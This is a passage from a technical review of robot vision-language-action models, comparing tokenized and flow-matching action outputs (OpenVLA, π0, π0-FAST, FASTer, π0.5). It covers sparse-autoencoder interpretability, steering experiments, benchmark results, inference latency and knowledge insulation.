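z_g is a short list of numbers (three in the steering tests), and D_g contains one direction for each number. The size of z_g shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows, for example, where the gripper is. The researchers trained both kinds of feature on about 52 million hidden states from MolmoAct2, an open VLA. They then looked for the fewest features that could redirect the predicted reach from one object to another, and tested those features on 52 new combinations of scene and instruction. The table gives the share of the activation-patching effect that the features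 reproduced.

| Place of the change | Groups needed | Effect | SAE features needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name in the instruction | 2.2 | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| Image positions | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| Position that the actions read | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98% |

The groups use fewer features, but each group has three numbers, so the SAE changes fewer numbers in total. Both methods redirect the predicted motion with only a few features at two of the three places, and neither needs the vocabulary to name those features.

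### Sparse autoencoders in a model that outputs bins

The strongest result against tokenization comes from OpenVLA and its 256 bins. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, inserting an SAE reduced its success to 0% at every layer except the last, although the SAEs reproduced 87 to 96% of the variation in the hidden states. Jin and colleagues found nearly the same with SAEs of their own:

| OpenVLA | Variation reproduced | Success |
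|---|---|---|
| No SAE | – | 68.0% |
| Layer 1 | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 17 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Layer 25 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Layer 32 (last) | 99.5% | 34.8% |

π0.5's success rate stayed between 95.8 and 97.8% when an SAE was applied at any of the tested layers in the backbone or the action expert. Without an SAE, it was about 97%.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also reports a 99.2% success rate with SAEs for OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same 7-billion-parameter backbone. That figure seems to be a mistake, because it is identical to OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Object without any SAE. The study's full comparison gives 80.1% with SAEs, which is still far above 0%.

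Both teams attribute the problem to the bins. OpenVLA picks the bin with the highest score, so a small error in the hidden state can make it choose a different bin. The wrong token then influences the rest of the seven-token command, and the resulting motion slightly alters the scene from which the model predicts its next command. In a continuous model, the same error should shift the motion only a little.

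Some evidence supports this. The SAEs missed about 7% of the variation on average in OpenVLA-OFT and 4 to 13% in OpenVLA, so the reconstructions were about equally good, but only one model failed. The two models' average hidden states are also almost identical in the first half of the network, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 in layers 2 to 16. This is weaker evidence, though, because a few very large values that both models share could produce that similarity.

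Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Neighboring bins differ by only 0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1, so an error that moves a command into the next bin does little harm. To cause failures, the errors would have to move commands into distant bins. That might happen where two different motions are about equally likely, but this is not the usual case. Jin and colleagues also found that the failed runs typically ended with commands near zero. The arm stopped, the images stopped changing, and the model kept outputting the same commands. Random errors in the bins would more likely make the arm jitter. A stall suggests that the SAE removed information the model needed, and that the model defaulted to a common token.

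An SAE can reproduce a high share of the variation and still lose information, because a few large numbers can account for most of that variation. In OpenVLA's deeper layers, only 3 to 8% of the SAE's features were ever active. In the first layer, 94% were active and the robot still failed every time, so inactive features cannot be the whole explanation.

OpenVLA-OFT also differs from OpenVLA in more than the output format:

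| | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One of 256 bins per value | Real numbers from an added network |
| Order | Seven tokens, one after another | All values at once |
| Commands per prediction | 1 | 8 |
| Predictions in 300 time steps | 300 | 38 |
| Success without an SAE | 68% | 95% |

OpenVLA makes eight times as many predictions per episode, and within each prediction, an error in an early token can affect later ones. It is also the weaker policy, so smaller errors may be enough to make it fail. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

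Some SAEs impair continuous models too. When the researchers allowed 32 active features instead of 64, π0.5 succeeded in 45% of runs across the four LIBERO sets and two layers of the action expert. With 128 active features, it succeeded in 85%. Nobody seems to have published the same test for OpenVLA, where more active features might let some of the failed runs succeed.

A simple experiment could isolate the effect of picking a single bin. With the SAE in place, the robot would execute the probability-weighted average of all bins instead of the most probable one. If the robot recovered, picking a single bin would have caused the stall. If it still stalled, the SAE must have damaged the information before that step.

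Researchers can also edit features without letting the reconstruction error into the model. Jin and colleagues calculate the SAE's output with and without the edit and add only the difference:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Dec is the SAE's second step, which turns features back into a hidden state, and z′ is the edited list. If nothing is edited, h′ equals h exactly. Switching off individual features with this method measurably lowered OpenVLA's success, so its bins don't prevent experiments on features. Reading features doesn't require inserting the SAE, as Ahmed and colleagues' failure detector shows for OpenVLA.

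Neither team tried π0-FAST, whose tokens could make the results better or worse. FAST needs fewer tokens per chunk than binning, so the model has fewer chances to pick a wrong token, but each wrong token affects the whole chunk and can make it impossible to decode.

### Steering both models toward success

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, applied one steering method to both π0.5 and π0-FAST. They ran each task about 15 times, collected the hidden states from successful and failed runs, and looked for directions that were active in the successes but not in the failures. For each group, they calculated a matrix called a conceptor:

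C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, I is the identity matrix, and α controls how many directions the conceptor lets through. A direction with variance λ is multiplied by λ/(λ + α⁻²), which is close to 1 for large variances and close to 0 for small ones. The two conceptors are then combined, and the result changes the hidden state h during new runs:

C_steer = (C_success⁻¹ + (I − C_failure)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

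h′ = [(1 − β)I + βC_steer]h

β sets the strength and was usually 0.1 or 0.3 in π0.5. Suppose α is 1 and a direction has a variance of 4 in the successes and 0.25 in the failures. The two conceptors then multiply it by 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined one by 0.67. With β = 0.1, the hidden state keeps 97% of its size in this direction. A direction with a variance of 4 in both groups keeps only 92%. The method therefore shrinks the whole hidden state slightly, but it shrinks the directions typical of success less.

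In π0.5, Miao and colleagues applied the matrix to the action expert, in most cases at the sixth or twelfth layer. They could use the same matrix in all ten denoising steps or fit one for each step. In π0-FAST, they describe using the backbone's last hidden state, just before the output matrix, at every action token. (Their tables name the last layer in one place and the twelfth in another.)

They compared COAST with two methods that add a fixed vector to the hidden state. In the first, the vector is the difference between the average successful and average failed hidden states. In the second, this difference is calculated from SAE features and converted back into a hidden-state vector. The table shows success rates in percent, with COAST using one matrix throughout.

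| Model and tasks | Unsteered | Average difference | SAE difference | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 43 | 47 | 60 | 76 |
| π0.5, Meta-World | 69 | 79 | 77 | 94 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | 42 | 49 | 55 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 62 | 71 | 76 | 84 |
| π0-FAST, Meta-World | 71 | 71 | 79 | 82 |

The unsteered success rates for LIBERO and Meta-World are low because the team chose versions from early in training, which fail often enough to supply examples of failure. COAST also raised π0.5's success on three real-robot tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. The team tested π0-FAST on those tasks only without steering.

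The way Miao and colleagues selected their results probably inflates the gains. They describe 30 new test runs per task, but an appendix table presents some of the same success rates as the best of many settings, with 15 runs each. For π0-FAST on Meta-World, they report the best of 20 settings, with 16 runs each. If a task's true success rate were 57% and no setting had any effect, the best of 20 independent sets of 16 runs would still average about 80%. Success across all 27 steered Meta-World tasks rose from 57% to 70%, so selection alone could explain this gain. Using the same starting positions for every setting would reduce the bias. The two simpler methods had only four settings each to choose from, which puts them at a disadvantage.

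For π0.5, a control makes the effect more credible. Over 26 Meta-World tasks, steering with a matrix of the same strength but random directions lowered success by 3 points, while COAST raised it by 22. The team reports no such control for π0-FAST, where the best evidence comes from four tasks that the unsteered model failed in all 16 runs. With no successes to learn from, the team only suppressed the directions typical of failure. Success rose to 38%, 12% and 6% on three of the tasks and stayed at zero on the fourth. The 38% is hard to attribute to luck, and the team reached it with two different settings.

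COAST helped π0.5 more than π0-FAST, even on Meta-World, where both began at about 70%. Tokenization need not be the reason, since the team intervened at different places. In the middle of π0.5's action expert, later layers can still build on the change. At π0-FAST's last hidden state, only the scores of the tokens are left to change:

uᵥ · h′ = (1 − β)(uᵥ · h) + β(uᵥ · C_steer h)

The first part multiplies every score by the same number, so only the second part can change which token scores highest. With π0-FAST, but not π0, a researcher could list the action tokens whose scores rise the most, decode them and see what motion the steering favors.

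These results show that changing hidden states can be useful even when a model outputs discrete tokens, but they don't refute the finding from OpenVLA. OpenVLA also kept part of its success when the SAE was at the last layer. COAST leaves most of the hidden state in place, and its SAE comparison only adds a vector, so it introduces no reconstruction error. Häon and colleagues changed neurons in earlier layers of π0-FAST and the robot still finished its task, while Li's intervention often made the model output tokens that could not be decoded. Settling whether π0-FAST shares OpenVLA's weakness would require inserting SAEs at several of its layers and separately counting the chunks that fail to decode and those that decode into the wrong motion.

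## What tokenization costs and gains in control

In most direct comparisons, π0-FAST, which outputs actions as tokens, completes about as many tasks as π0 and follows instructions at least as well. However, it takes several times as long to compute each motion.

### The original comparison

Pertsch and colleagues trained both designs side by side on four datasets, with these results:

| Training data | Test | Score | Result |
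|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Four sets of simulated tasks | Tasks completed | About equal |
| Shirt folding, 50 Hz | Five shirts, laid flat | Shirts folded | About equal |
| Table clearing, 20 Hz | Twelve objects, some on top of others | Objects put in the right container | π0-FAST needed a third of the training steps |
| DROID, 15 Hz | 44 trials in new scenes | Points for partial progress | π0-FAST higher |

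The LIBERO and shirt-folding datasets each contain less than 50 hours, and the team concludes that tokens speed up learning on large datasets. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of arms.

One possible reason π0-FAST learns faster is that a recorded chunk has the same target tokens each time it appears in training. π0's target, A − ε, changes with every draw of the noise ε, so the network has to average over many draws to learn from the chunk. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

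The DROID instructions included "put the black sponge in the blue bowl", and the robot typically earned one point for picking up the correct object and another for placing it correctly. π0 often ignored the instruction and lost points. With DROID's 44 trials, a success rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 15 percentage points, though partial credit narrows it somewhat. The paper's charts show 95% intervals for every task, but the paper states the number of trials only for DROID.

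For the general-purpose models, the team added three tasks: packing seven groceries into a paper bag, taking two slices of toast out of a toaster, and folding laundry from a hamper. Before the laundry test, they trained the models further on a small set of high-quality demonstrations. π0-FAST matched the fully trained π0 even on laundry, the hardest task, and clearly outperformed a π0 trained with the same amount of compute. In these tests, using tokens shortened training without lowering final success. Still, robot tests with few trials can miss a moderate difference between two models.

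### Blind tests at seven universities

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies on DROID arms. For each comparison, a server picked two policies at random. The evaluator chose a scene and an instruction, then ran both policies from nearly the same starting conditions without knowing which was which. The evaluator gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, named the better one and explained the choice. The evaluator then ran and scored the other five policies on the same task, so the 612 comparisons produced 4,284 runs.

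π0-FAST had the highest average progress over all these runs. Policies with compressed tokens did better than those with flow matching, including π0, while a policy with simple bins did poorly on nearly all tasks. The DROID versions of π0 and π0-FAST in the pool carry over the unequal training of their base models, but FAST policies also did better than flow-matching ones when both were built directly on PaliGemma.

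The evaluators' preferences gave a similar order. The usual way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that A beats B with probability σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This ignores the difficulty of the task. Atreya and colleagues therefore add a difficulty τ. In simplified form, the probability that A succeeds where B fails is

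σ(θ_A − τ) · (1 − σ(θ_B − τ))

Suppose A solves 60% of the medium tasks and B solves 40%. Then A succeeds and B fails in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons. With the same gap in ability, A would solve 90% of the easy tasks and B 80%, so A would succeed and B fail in only 18% of comparisons. An evaluator who picks easy tasks therefore learns less about which policy is better.

The team also ranked the seven policies using the 44-trial DROID test from the FAST paper. That ranking matched the one from all 4,284 runs much less closely than rankings from the blind comparisons did. The FAST paper's DROID result is therefore weaker evidence than the blind tests, although both favor π0-FAST. Karl Pertsch helped lead both studies, but the evaluators were blinded, which limits any influence this could have had.

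According to Atreya and colleagues, the token policies did better at picking and placing, stacking and sorting because they followed instructions more precisely. The flow-matching policies did well at continuous motions such as sliding and wiping. As part of this analysis, a language model wrote a report on each policy from the evaluators' comments. Its report on π0-FAST departs from this pattern in places, describing the policy's sliding as smoother than its rivals' and its stacking as mixed. The report also describes π0-FAST as rarely idle but lists frequent freezing among its weaknesses.

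The freezing could come from token sequences that don't decode. The decoder replaces them with zeros, which roughly stop a DROID arm. The next images then look almost the same, so a model that always picks the most probable token may output the same invalid sequence again. Counting the decoder's error messages during a freeze would test this.

### Two scores for π0-FAST

π0-FAST has done much worse than π0 in some simulated tests and slightly better in others. Liu and colleagues, who developed the FASTer tokenizer, list both results in one table, as success rates in percent. SimplerEnv simulates real robot setups, and its Bridge tasks test models trained on BridgeData V2.

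| Model | LIBERO, average | LIBERO-Long | SimplerEnv Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 85.2 | 66.7 |
| π0-FAST, relative chunks | 85.5 | 60.2 | 32.1 |
| π0-FAST, delta chunks | 94.2 | 86.8 | 76.5 |
| PaliGemma with bins | 54.1 | 31.2 | 40.9 |

In the second row, tokens lower the LIBERO score by nine points and halve the successes on Bridge. In the third row, they do not change the LIBERO score and they raise the Bridge score by ten points, so the second row alone is not enough to judge how tokens affect control.

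A relative chunk normally gives each position as a change from the arm's position at the start of the chunk, and a delta chunk gives it as a change from the previous step. If an arm moves 0.2 per step, the relative chunk is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and the delta chunk is 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2.

This choice can affect FAST because its rounding error is proportional to the range of the values. Suppose an arm moves by at most v per step and a chunk has ten steps. Delta values then reach v, while relative values reach 10v. With relative chunks, the root-mean-square position error can reach 0.05 × 10v, or 0.5v. With delta chunks, errors add up over the steps, but their total depends only on the rounding of the lowest coefficient, so the final position is off by at most 0.05 × √10 × v, or about 0.16v. π0 doesn't round, so it wouldn't have this problem. Liu and colleagues classify π0 as a relative-action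 model, and it still reaches 94.2%.

But the two rows may differ in more than format. The team ran 120 trials per Bridge task, which cannot produce the relative version's 21.9% on the carrot task, because 26 successes would give 21.7% and 27 would give 22.5%. That row may therefore come from a different test. The row's LIBERO average equals the score of the version that Physical Intelligence offers for download. On LIBERO-Long, the first two rows also match the success rates in *SAFE*, so the 25-point gap there may be specific to that version and need not apply to tokens in general.

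The Bridge average also combines tasks with very different results. With delta chunks, π0-FAST succeeded in 88.3% of trials on the carrot task, compared with 58.3% for π0, but on the eggplant task π0-FAST succeeded in 71.7% and π0 in 88.3%. With 120 trials each, chance is unlikely to explain either gap, but a second training run of the same design might give different results.

### Changed cameras, lighting and instructions

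*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the downloadable LIBERO versions of π0 and π0-FAST under seven kinds of change. It started with 14,000 altered tasks and removed those that all or most of its models could solve, leaving 10,030. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Change | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 65.1 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.6 |
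| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| Background | 81.4 | 73.2 |
| Blur and other image noise | 79.0 | 74.4 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| All tasks | 53.6 | 61.6 |

π0-FAST's overall lead comes entirely from the 1,599 tasks with a changed camera. On the other 8,431 tasks, both models succeed about 61% of the time. π0-FAST did this well although it had the lower success rate on the original tasks (85.5% compared with 94.2%).

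π0 may have done worse than π0-FAST on the camera tasks because it relies more on the outside camera, the only one the changes affected. OpenVLA-OFT, which normally also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist, succeeded in 56.4% of these tasks. A version without the wrist camera succeeded in 10.4%, close to π0's result. Blacking out each camera in turn would test this explanation. Even if π0 does rely more on the outside camera, the output format may not be the cause, since π0 and π0-FAST also differ in their training and in how they receive the joint angles.

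The scores for reworded instructions are little evidence of instruction following, because the task stayed the same and a robot that ignored the words could still succeed. When Fei and colleagues changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell to nearly zero, and the models they tested mostly carried out the original task. Results from Li's experiments in LIBERO, which changed the instruction halfway through a run, even favored π0.

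The evidence that π0-FAST follows instructions better therefore comes from DROID robots, where scenes and instructions vary far more. It applies to these two models as trained. π0's weaker instruction following may be due less to its continuous output than to the velocity gradients that reached its backbone during training.

### What rounding removes

FAST's rounding changes each cosine coefficient by at most 0.05. Multiplying by 20 instead of 10 before rounding would halve this limit, but fewer coefficients would round to zero, so the model would output more tokens and take longer. Pertsch and colleagues varied this setting on six datasets and found that learned tokenizers compressed motions better when a rough reconstruction was enough, while FAST compressed them better when high accuracy was needed.

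Short corrections suffer most from the rounding. Suppose an arm stays still for a chunk of 15 time steps, except for one small nudge of size h. The cosine transform spreads the nudge over all 15 coefficients, each of which is at most

h · √(2/15) = 0.37h

If h is below about 0.137, every coefficient is smaller than 0.05 and rounds to zero, so the nudge disappears from the training data. That threshold is nearly 7% of the range from −1 to 1. Binning would keep a nudge of that size, which spans about 17 intervals. FAST keeps a correction that lasts for the whole chunk if it is larger than 0.05/√15, or about 0.013.

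Losing a nudge does no harm if it was only a tremor in the demonstrator's hand. Liu and colleagues point out that many small differences between a recorded motion and its reconstruction are motor or sensor noise. For the rest, they estimate that an error of around 0.01, in meters or radians, noticeably reduces a robot's accuracy. They therefore measure the share of commands that a tokenizer reproduces within a tolerance σ:

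VRR = (commands with an error below σ) / (all commands)

By this measure, their own tokenizer beats FAST when both have the same amount of training data. In their example plots, FAST+ reproduces most chunks to within 0.01 on the normalized scale, so typical errors are much smaller than the worst case.

Robot tests haven't shown that rounding limits π0-FAST in practice. It matched π0 at folding laundry, which requires precise grasps. In the blind tests, it had trouble inserting a portafilter into a coffee grinder and stacking small cubes, but policies that don't round also struggled with precise alignment. A direct test would be to train π0 on data that had first gone through FAST's rounding. If π0 then failed at insertions it could do before, the rounding would be the cause.

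There is even less evidence about smoothness. A FAST chunk consists mostly of slow cosine waves, so motion within a chunk should be smooth, but it can still jump between chunks. The blind tests measured progress and preference, not how abruptly the arm accelerated. When two policies had the same progress score, evaluators sometimes preferred the quicker or more decisive one, but this doesn't show that it moved more smoothly.

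### Why a chunk takes 750 milliseconds

On an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, π0 typically predicts one second of motion within 100 milliseconds. Pertsch and colleagues report about 750 milliseconds for π0-FAST.

| | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Passes needed to produce the motion | 10 | 30 to 60 |
| Parameters used in each pass | 300 million | About 2 billion |
| Passes times parameters | 3 billion | 60 to 120 billion |
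| Time per chunk | 100 ms | 750 ms |

π0-FAST needs one pass per token, and in both models each pass has to wait for the one before it. By the third row, π0-FAST does 20 to 40 times as much work. Its total time is only about 7.5 times as long, partly because both models first have to process the images and the instruction.

π0-FAST's delay also varies, because complicated motions need more tokens. For whole-body motion, Liu and colleagues report a delay of roughly three seconds for a chunk that covers two.

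### What the delay does to a moving task

If the arm stands still during each prediction and then carries out a full one-second chunk, it moves 57% of the time with π0-FAST and 91% with π0. Pertsch and colleagues found that π0-FAST's longer delay made their tests much slower but did not hurt performance. The objects in their tasks stayed still, so the scene had not changed by the time the arm moved.

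This is no longer true when something moves. An object on a conveyor belt that travels at 20 cm per second moves 2 cm during π0's prediction and 15 cm during π0-FAST's. The gripper would close where the object used to be, unless the model had learned to aim ahead of it.

Even if π0-FAST predicts the next chunk while the arm is still moving, the robot can still run out of up-to-date commands. Suppose the cameras take their images at time 0 and the chunk covers the following second. π0-FAST finishes the chunk at 0.75 seconds, when three quarters of its commands are already out of date. The remaining commands last until 1 second, but the next chunk isn't ready until 1.5 seconds. To avoid this gap, each prediction must take no more than half the time a chunk covers. π0 meets this condition easily. π0-FAST could use longer chunks, but they would need more tokens and rely on older images.

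The blind tests don't measure this drawback either. The policies ran on remote servers, and Atreya and colleagues considered the network delay negligible because the tasks were static. They expect faster tasks to require at least some computing next to the robot. π0-FAST's first place in their ranking therefore doesn't show how well it would perform on faster tasks, such as catching a rolling ball.

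### Faster tokenizers and decoders

Pertsch and colleagues suggest speeding up π0-FAST with techniques from language models that would leave FAST itself unchanged. Examples include storing weights with fewer bits and speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together. The team did not test these techniques on π0-FAST.

FASTer instead changes both the tokens and the way the model writes them. Its tokenizer is a neural network that compresses a chunk into a few vectors z and then replaces each vector with entries from three lists of 4,096 vectors. It picks the entry closest to z from the first list, subtracts it, and approximates the remainder with the next list:

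r₁ = z, rᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ − Qᵢ(rᵢ)

where Qᵢ(rᵢ) is the closest entry in list i. For a single number, 0.73 might become 0.5 from the first list plus 0.2 from the second, leaving 0.03 for the third. The first entries therefore describe the motion roughly and the later ones refine it, much as FAST starts with low frequencies.

For one arm, every chunk has exactly 21 tokens. The model writes them in three blocks of seven, with one pass per block, and a small action expert does the writing. Liu and colleagues measured these times on an RTX 5090, a newer card, for predictions with one arm:

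| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 16 ms |
| Processing images and text in the backbone | 72 ms |
| Writing the tokens in three passes | 22 ms |
| Turning tokens into commands | 3 ms |
| Total | 112 ms |

Generating the same 21 tokens one at a time would take about 134 ms, instead of 22 ms in blocks. With blocks, most of the model's running time goes to processing the images and the instruction, so faster decoding could save little more.

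The team also timed π0 and π0-FAST on the same card:

| Robot | π0 | π0-FAST | FASTer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm (LIBERO) | 176 ms | 197–556 ms | 112 ms |
| Whole body, 21 values per command | 225 ms | 1,100–3,000 ms | 237 ms |

A model with discrete tokens can therefore be as fast as π0. These times aren't directly comparable with those from the RTX 4090, because the software and chunk sizes differ. π0 took longer here, even though the card is newer.

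FASTer also succeeded more often than either π0 or π0-FAST, reaching 97.9% on LIBERO and 87.9% on the Bridge tasks. The tokenizer's contribution depends on the backbone. In models trained on LIBERO without earlier robot training, replacing FAST with FASTer raised the success rate from 93.5% to 94.8% with PaliGemma 2, a later version of π0's backbone, and from 79.4% to 96.7% with InternVL3.5.

Unlike π0 and π0-FAST, FASTer has an action expert that outputs tokens. On the Bridge tasks, the model succeeded in 75.6% of trials without this expert, 23.6% with an expert trained from scratch, and 87.9% with one that had earlier robot training. All three versions output discrete tokens, so success can depend heavily on which weights produce the tokens and how those weights were trained.

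When the model writes tokens in blocks, it picks each of a block's seven tokens without conditioning on the other six, so the tokens could conflict. In the obstacle example, one token could describe a motion to the left and another a motion to the right. Writing tokens one at a time avoids this risk. The LIBERO results show no sign of the problem, since success was 97.9% with blocks and 95.4% without, but tasks with two equally good paths would be a harder test.

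The learned tokens also make interpretation harder. FASTer still provides a probability for every token, but it turns tokens into commands with a neural network instead of the cosine formula. A researcher can therefore learn what a token does only by swapping it for another and comparing the decoded motions.

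## Models that train on tokens and act by flow matching

π0.5 avoids the delay of π0-FAST by never writing action tokens while the robot is running. Its backbone learns to predict them during training, but an action expert produces the motion by flow matching, as in π0. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues refined this recipe in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) by keeping the action expert's gradients out of the backbone. The robot gets faster motions, but the action tokens that an analyst can read no longer control it.

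### Two losses and a blocked gradient

Freezing PaliGemma would protect it from the early gradients of a randomly initialized action expert. But it had not learned from robot data, and when Driess and colleagues froze it, the model scored 0% at folding shirts. They therefore train the backbone to predict the FAST tokens of each recorded chunk, while the action expert learns the same chunk by flow matching:

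L = −Σᵢ log p(Tᵢ | T₁, …, Tᵢ₋₁, o, ℓ) + λ ‖v(X(τ), o, ℓ) − (A − ε)‖²

The sum is π0-FAST's loss, the squared error is π0's, and λ sets the balance between them. To separate their effects, the program blocks gradients wherever the action expert reads from the backbone. For a backbone position j, action slot i uses

score = qᵢ · sg(kⱼ), contribution = αᵢⱼ sg(vⱼ)

where q, k and v are the query, key and value from the attention step and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The function sg, or stop-gradient, returns its input unchanged but makes the training program treat it as a constant. The flow-matching loss then changes only the action expert, and the token loss changes only the backbone. Since the two losses act on separate weights, λ can simply be 1.

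A mask also keeps the action slots and the action tokens from attending to each other. Without it, the slots could learn to copy the recorded actions from the tokens during training, but those recorded actions aren't available when the robot runs. Training both outputs takes about 20% more computation per step than training one.

The original recipe in *π0.5* (2025) has two stages. It first trains the backbone to predict text and action tokens, then adds an action expert and trains the whole model with both losses, without blocking the gradients. Physical Intelligence's repository describes the released π0.5 as trained with knowledge insulation, so the name π0.5 can refer to either recipe. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), π0.6 uses the insulated, single-stage version. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) describes a softer form of insulation that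 still lets the backbone adapt its visual representations to the robot.

### How the insulated model compares

For the robot tests, Driess and colleagues retrained π0 and π0-FAST on their own data and ran ten episodes per task and model. The table combines their paper's results with p-values from Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025). Each p-value compares a model with the insulated one.

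| Test | Insulated model | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, average score | 0.55 ± 0.09 | 0.49 ± 0.09 | 0.45 ± 0.09 |
| LIBERO, average success | 93.3% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| LIBERO-Long, success | 84.8% | 85.2% | 60.2% |
| Shirt folding, p-value | – | 0.002 | 0.782 |
| Items into a drawer, p-value | – | below 0.001 | 0.030 |

The insulated model clearly beat π0 on the last two tasks. It also beat π0-FAST on the drawer task, but there was no reliable difference between them on shirt folding. The DROID scores are also too close to rank the models. Even if ± 0.09 is a 95% interval, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 0.13. On LIBERO, the insulated model did about as well as π0. The π0-FAST figures there match those of the weaker version from the previous section, so they probably understate how well models that output tokens can perform.

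The insulated model's advantage in speed is clearer. It cleared a table in half the time π0-FAST took. It also learned the task as quickly as π0-FAST, while π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level.

π0-FAST and the insulated model both followed instructions well, and π0 did not. On the drawer task, π0-FAST usually went for the right object but often failed to open the drawer. The paper shows the rates for following instructions only in charts. An outside project's notes, *π0.5 + Knowledge Insulation*, put them at about 75% for the insulated model on the drawer task and 5 to 10% when the gradients reached the backbone. These are approximate readings, not published values.

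Another of the paper's baselines helps explain why π0 ignores instructions. It produces continuous motions with the backbone's own weights, so only the small maps into and out of the network are new. It is similar to the continuous model without an action expert in the four-model experiment proposed earlier. This baseline followed instructions better than π0, which suggests that π0's weakness comes more from attaching a large set of random weights than from continuous output itself.

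Driess and colleagues also gave π0 the joint angles as text, and it still did worse than the insulated model. The format therefore can't explain that gap. A model with unblocked gradients also followed instructions well when the team added ordinary image-and-text data to its training, so blocking gradients isn't the only remedy.

The benefit was smaller in a later test. In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) continued training the released π0.5 on two-armed tasks. Blocking the action expert's gradients raised the average score from 59.1 to 67.1, or from 67.6 to 72.6 when the model also learned to write subtasks in words. Their action expert was already trained at the start, so its gradients may have done less damage than those of a randomly initialized one.

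### Explaining a prediction that the robot doesn't carry out

The token loss trains the backbone's output matrix to rank action tokens, so vocabulary projection and token attribution apply again. A researcher could decode a token for closing the gripper and find the image patches that made it likely. But the action expert might keep the gripper open, and the researcher would then have explained a motion the robot never made.

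The architecture shows where a change inside the network could affect each output:

| Place of the change | Token output | Flow-matching output |
|---|---|---|
| Image and instruction positions, layers 1 to 17 | Can change | Can change |
| Action-token positions, any layer | Can change | Cannot change |
| Feed-forward neurons in the backbone's last layer | Can change | Cannot change |
| Action expert | Cannot change | Can change |

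The neurons in the last layer are the most misleading case because they have no effect on the motion, yet in π0.5 they could be the easiest to connect with it. In an insulated model, unlike in π0, the token loss trains these neurons, so their value vectors may favor meaningful action tokens, as in π0-FAST.

Some tokens still affect the robot. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that the full π0.5 generates text before it generates the motion. The text is a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert can take it as input. Attributing those words to the image would explain an intermediate decision that reaches the action expert, although that decision might not affect the motion.

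The FineART model works the same way. On an unseen long task where people supplied the subtasks, it succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 16% for a matched model without subtask training, so a model can evidently learn to act on subtask text.

### When the two outputs should agree

Both outputs learn from the same recorded chunks and read the same keys and values at the image and instruction positions. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that the action expert gets no other information about the scene. If the backbone represents a cup as a bowl, both outputs receive the same wrong information. In a familiar scene with only one sensible motion, they should differ by little more than FAST's rounding error.

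However, each output processes this information with its own weights, so the action expert's queries can select different features from those the action tokens use. An insulated model has no loss term that rewards agreement, and the mask prevents either output from using the other to correct itself. Training fits both outputs to the demonstrations, so they are most likely to disagree in unfamiliar scenes, where an explanation would be most useful.

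The token and flow-matching outputs can also differ on a single chunk even if their learned distributions are identical. Suppose both assign a 60% probability to passing an obstacle on the left and 40% to passing it on the right. If the model always picks the most probable tokens, the token output always goes left, while the flow-matching output goes left in 60% of runs. If the model samples the tokens instead, the two outputs choose the same side in only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs, so comparing single chunks would make the identical distributions look unrelated.

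### A test of agreement

A researcher can avoid this problem by drawing many chunks from each output on the same observation. Let T be a motion decoded from random tokens and F a motion from the action expert, both on the same scale and covering the same time steps. T′ and F′ are further independent samples. The energy distance between the outputs is

E = 2 · mean‖T − F‖ − mean‖T − T′‖ − mean‖F − F′‖

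E is zero if the two distributions are the same. In the obstacle example, where one joint value is 0.8 for left and −0.8 for right, E is zero if both outputs go left 60% of the time. If the action expert instead goes left 90% of the time, E rises to 0.29. Encoding the expert's motions with FAST and decoding them before the comparison would keep rounding from counting as disagreement. The researcher should separately count the token sequences that fail to decode.

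A small distance on ordinary scenes is weak evidence, since both outputs may simply repeat the usual motion. The next step is to change the instruction from "left" to "right" and see how the average motion of each output changes. If Δ_T and Δ_F are those changes, their cosine similarity

cos = (Δ_T · Δ_F) / (‖Δ_T‖ ‖Δ_F‖)

is 1 if both outputs change in the same direction and −1 if they change in opposite directions. The sizes matter too, because the cosine says little when one output barely moves.

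The researcher then keeps the original instruction and steers the backbone, for example by adding the average difference between the "right" and "left" hidden states at the instruction positions of an early layer. This can affect both the tokens and the action expert's motion, so both should change if they share a cause. If only the tokens change, the action expert doesn't use the steered direction. If only the motion changes, token attribution would miss something that controls the robot.

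As controls, the researcher would also add random vectors of the same length and change the neurons in the backbone's last layer. Changing those neurons may alter the tokens, but it must leave the expert's motion exactly the same if the noise is fixed.

### The nearest measurements

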